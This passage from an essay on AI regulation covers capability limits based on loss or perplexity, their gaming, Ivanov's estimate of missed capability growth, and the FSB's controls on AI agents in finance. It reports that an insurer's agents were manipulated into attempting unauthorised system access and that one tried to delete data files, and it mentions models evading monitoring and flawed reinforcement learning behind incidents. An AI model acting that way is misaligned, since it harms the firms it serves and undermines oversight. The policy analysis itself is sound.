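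凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the examples Kaplan gave. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks a laboratory could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as good. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

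Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much capability growth a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier for such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier would otherwise gain 10 points a year, it could still gain about 5 under the limit.

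Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading laboratories' private models, or whether it would still hold once a limit is in force. Lucas's critique suggests that the true figure could be higher, because the estimate comes from years when companies had no limit to work around.

A cap on perplexity would shift researchers' efforts to reinforcement learning, much as lending shifts to non-banks in the mortgage example. The official number would then improve by more than the underlying risk. A limit on AI should therefore cover every stage of training, just as the credit-to-GDP gap counts loans from every lender.

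Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would be harder to avoid, but they would require judgement again. If a new model stays within the limit on loss and is no better at evading monitors but makes research a third faster, somebody has to decide whether the laboratory may continue. Pachocki had also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two disagree less about using a single number than about how much to rely on perplexity.

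In Kaplan's version, the laboratories would make the commitments themselves, and a company could prefer whichever measure restrains its competitors more. Nothing in the exchange shows that either company chose its position for that reason, and Kaplan's examples are persuasive whoever gives them. But an outside overseer would want to choose its own indicators and check the laboratories' figures.

### What financial regulators have proposed

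Financial regulators have been more cautious. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted in June 2026 on 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes several controls on AI agents. A firm can give each agent an identity, limit which systems and other agents it may deal with, and record its transactions. The firm can also keep a switch that stops the agent and require a person to approve large payments.

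The practices would reduce some real dangers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), which covers the final version of 15 October, reports that a large life insurer found in tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

But this is microprudential advice, for each firm to apply to its own agents. The consultation report recognises that firms relying on the same models may behave alike and make a crisis worse, that agents may interact in unexpected ways, and that people cannot realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time as the number of agents grows. Yet a bank that follows all 12 practices could have an excellent record of its own agents' trades and not know that a hundred other banks' agents were making the same ones.

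The practices are also voluntary, and the FSB's decisions are not binding. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design the practices to address the risks of the most advanced models. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, nevertheless expect the practices to influence how supervisors treat firms, so they may have some force.

The FSB would probably have chosen voluntary practices even without capture by the industry, because it is an international body without legal powers. Many respondents to the FSB (2026) consultation were trade associations for banks and insurers. GFMA (2026), the letter from the Global Financial Markets Association, urged the FSB to keep to broad principles and avoid turning its examples into prescriptive rules. That letter came in July, after the FSB had already ruled out a prescriptive approach in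 its June draft, so it did not cause the decision. The industry may have had influence earlier, since the FSB drew on contributions from financial firms and their technology suppliers.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation has to cover the suppliers of AI as well as the firms using it, and that checking firms' conduct afterwards is no longer an effective way to manage the risk. They analyse British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance, together with the EU's AI Act. These rules assume that the firm using a technology understands and controls it. With an AI agent, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a customer will use it, the customer may not know those weaknesses, and other companies may have altered the system in between. Microsoft funded the research, but the conclusion does not seem to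 favour it, since Microsoft supplies AI itself.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose something closer to a system-level overseer for finance. Regulators would run their own AI agents to collect anonymised data from many firms and look for collusion or instability across the sector. These agents could monitor the sector faster than any committee could. But with anonymised data, regulators might see that firms' agents were starting to herd without knowing whose to stop, and the regulators' agents could share blind spots with the agents they watch if both ran on the same models.

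None of these plans relies on an authority that already has the necessary powers. Kurshan and colleagues found no comprehensive system for governing AI in finance at the end of 2025. Mehta's plan would begin as a voluntary pilot because the two American agencies it relies on, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot compel laboratories to report incidents or enforce safeguards. If the 5,000 manufacturers' agents had started their rush in late 2026, none of these bodies could have stopped them all, though each firm could have stopped its own agent.
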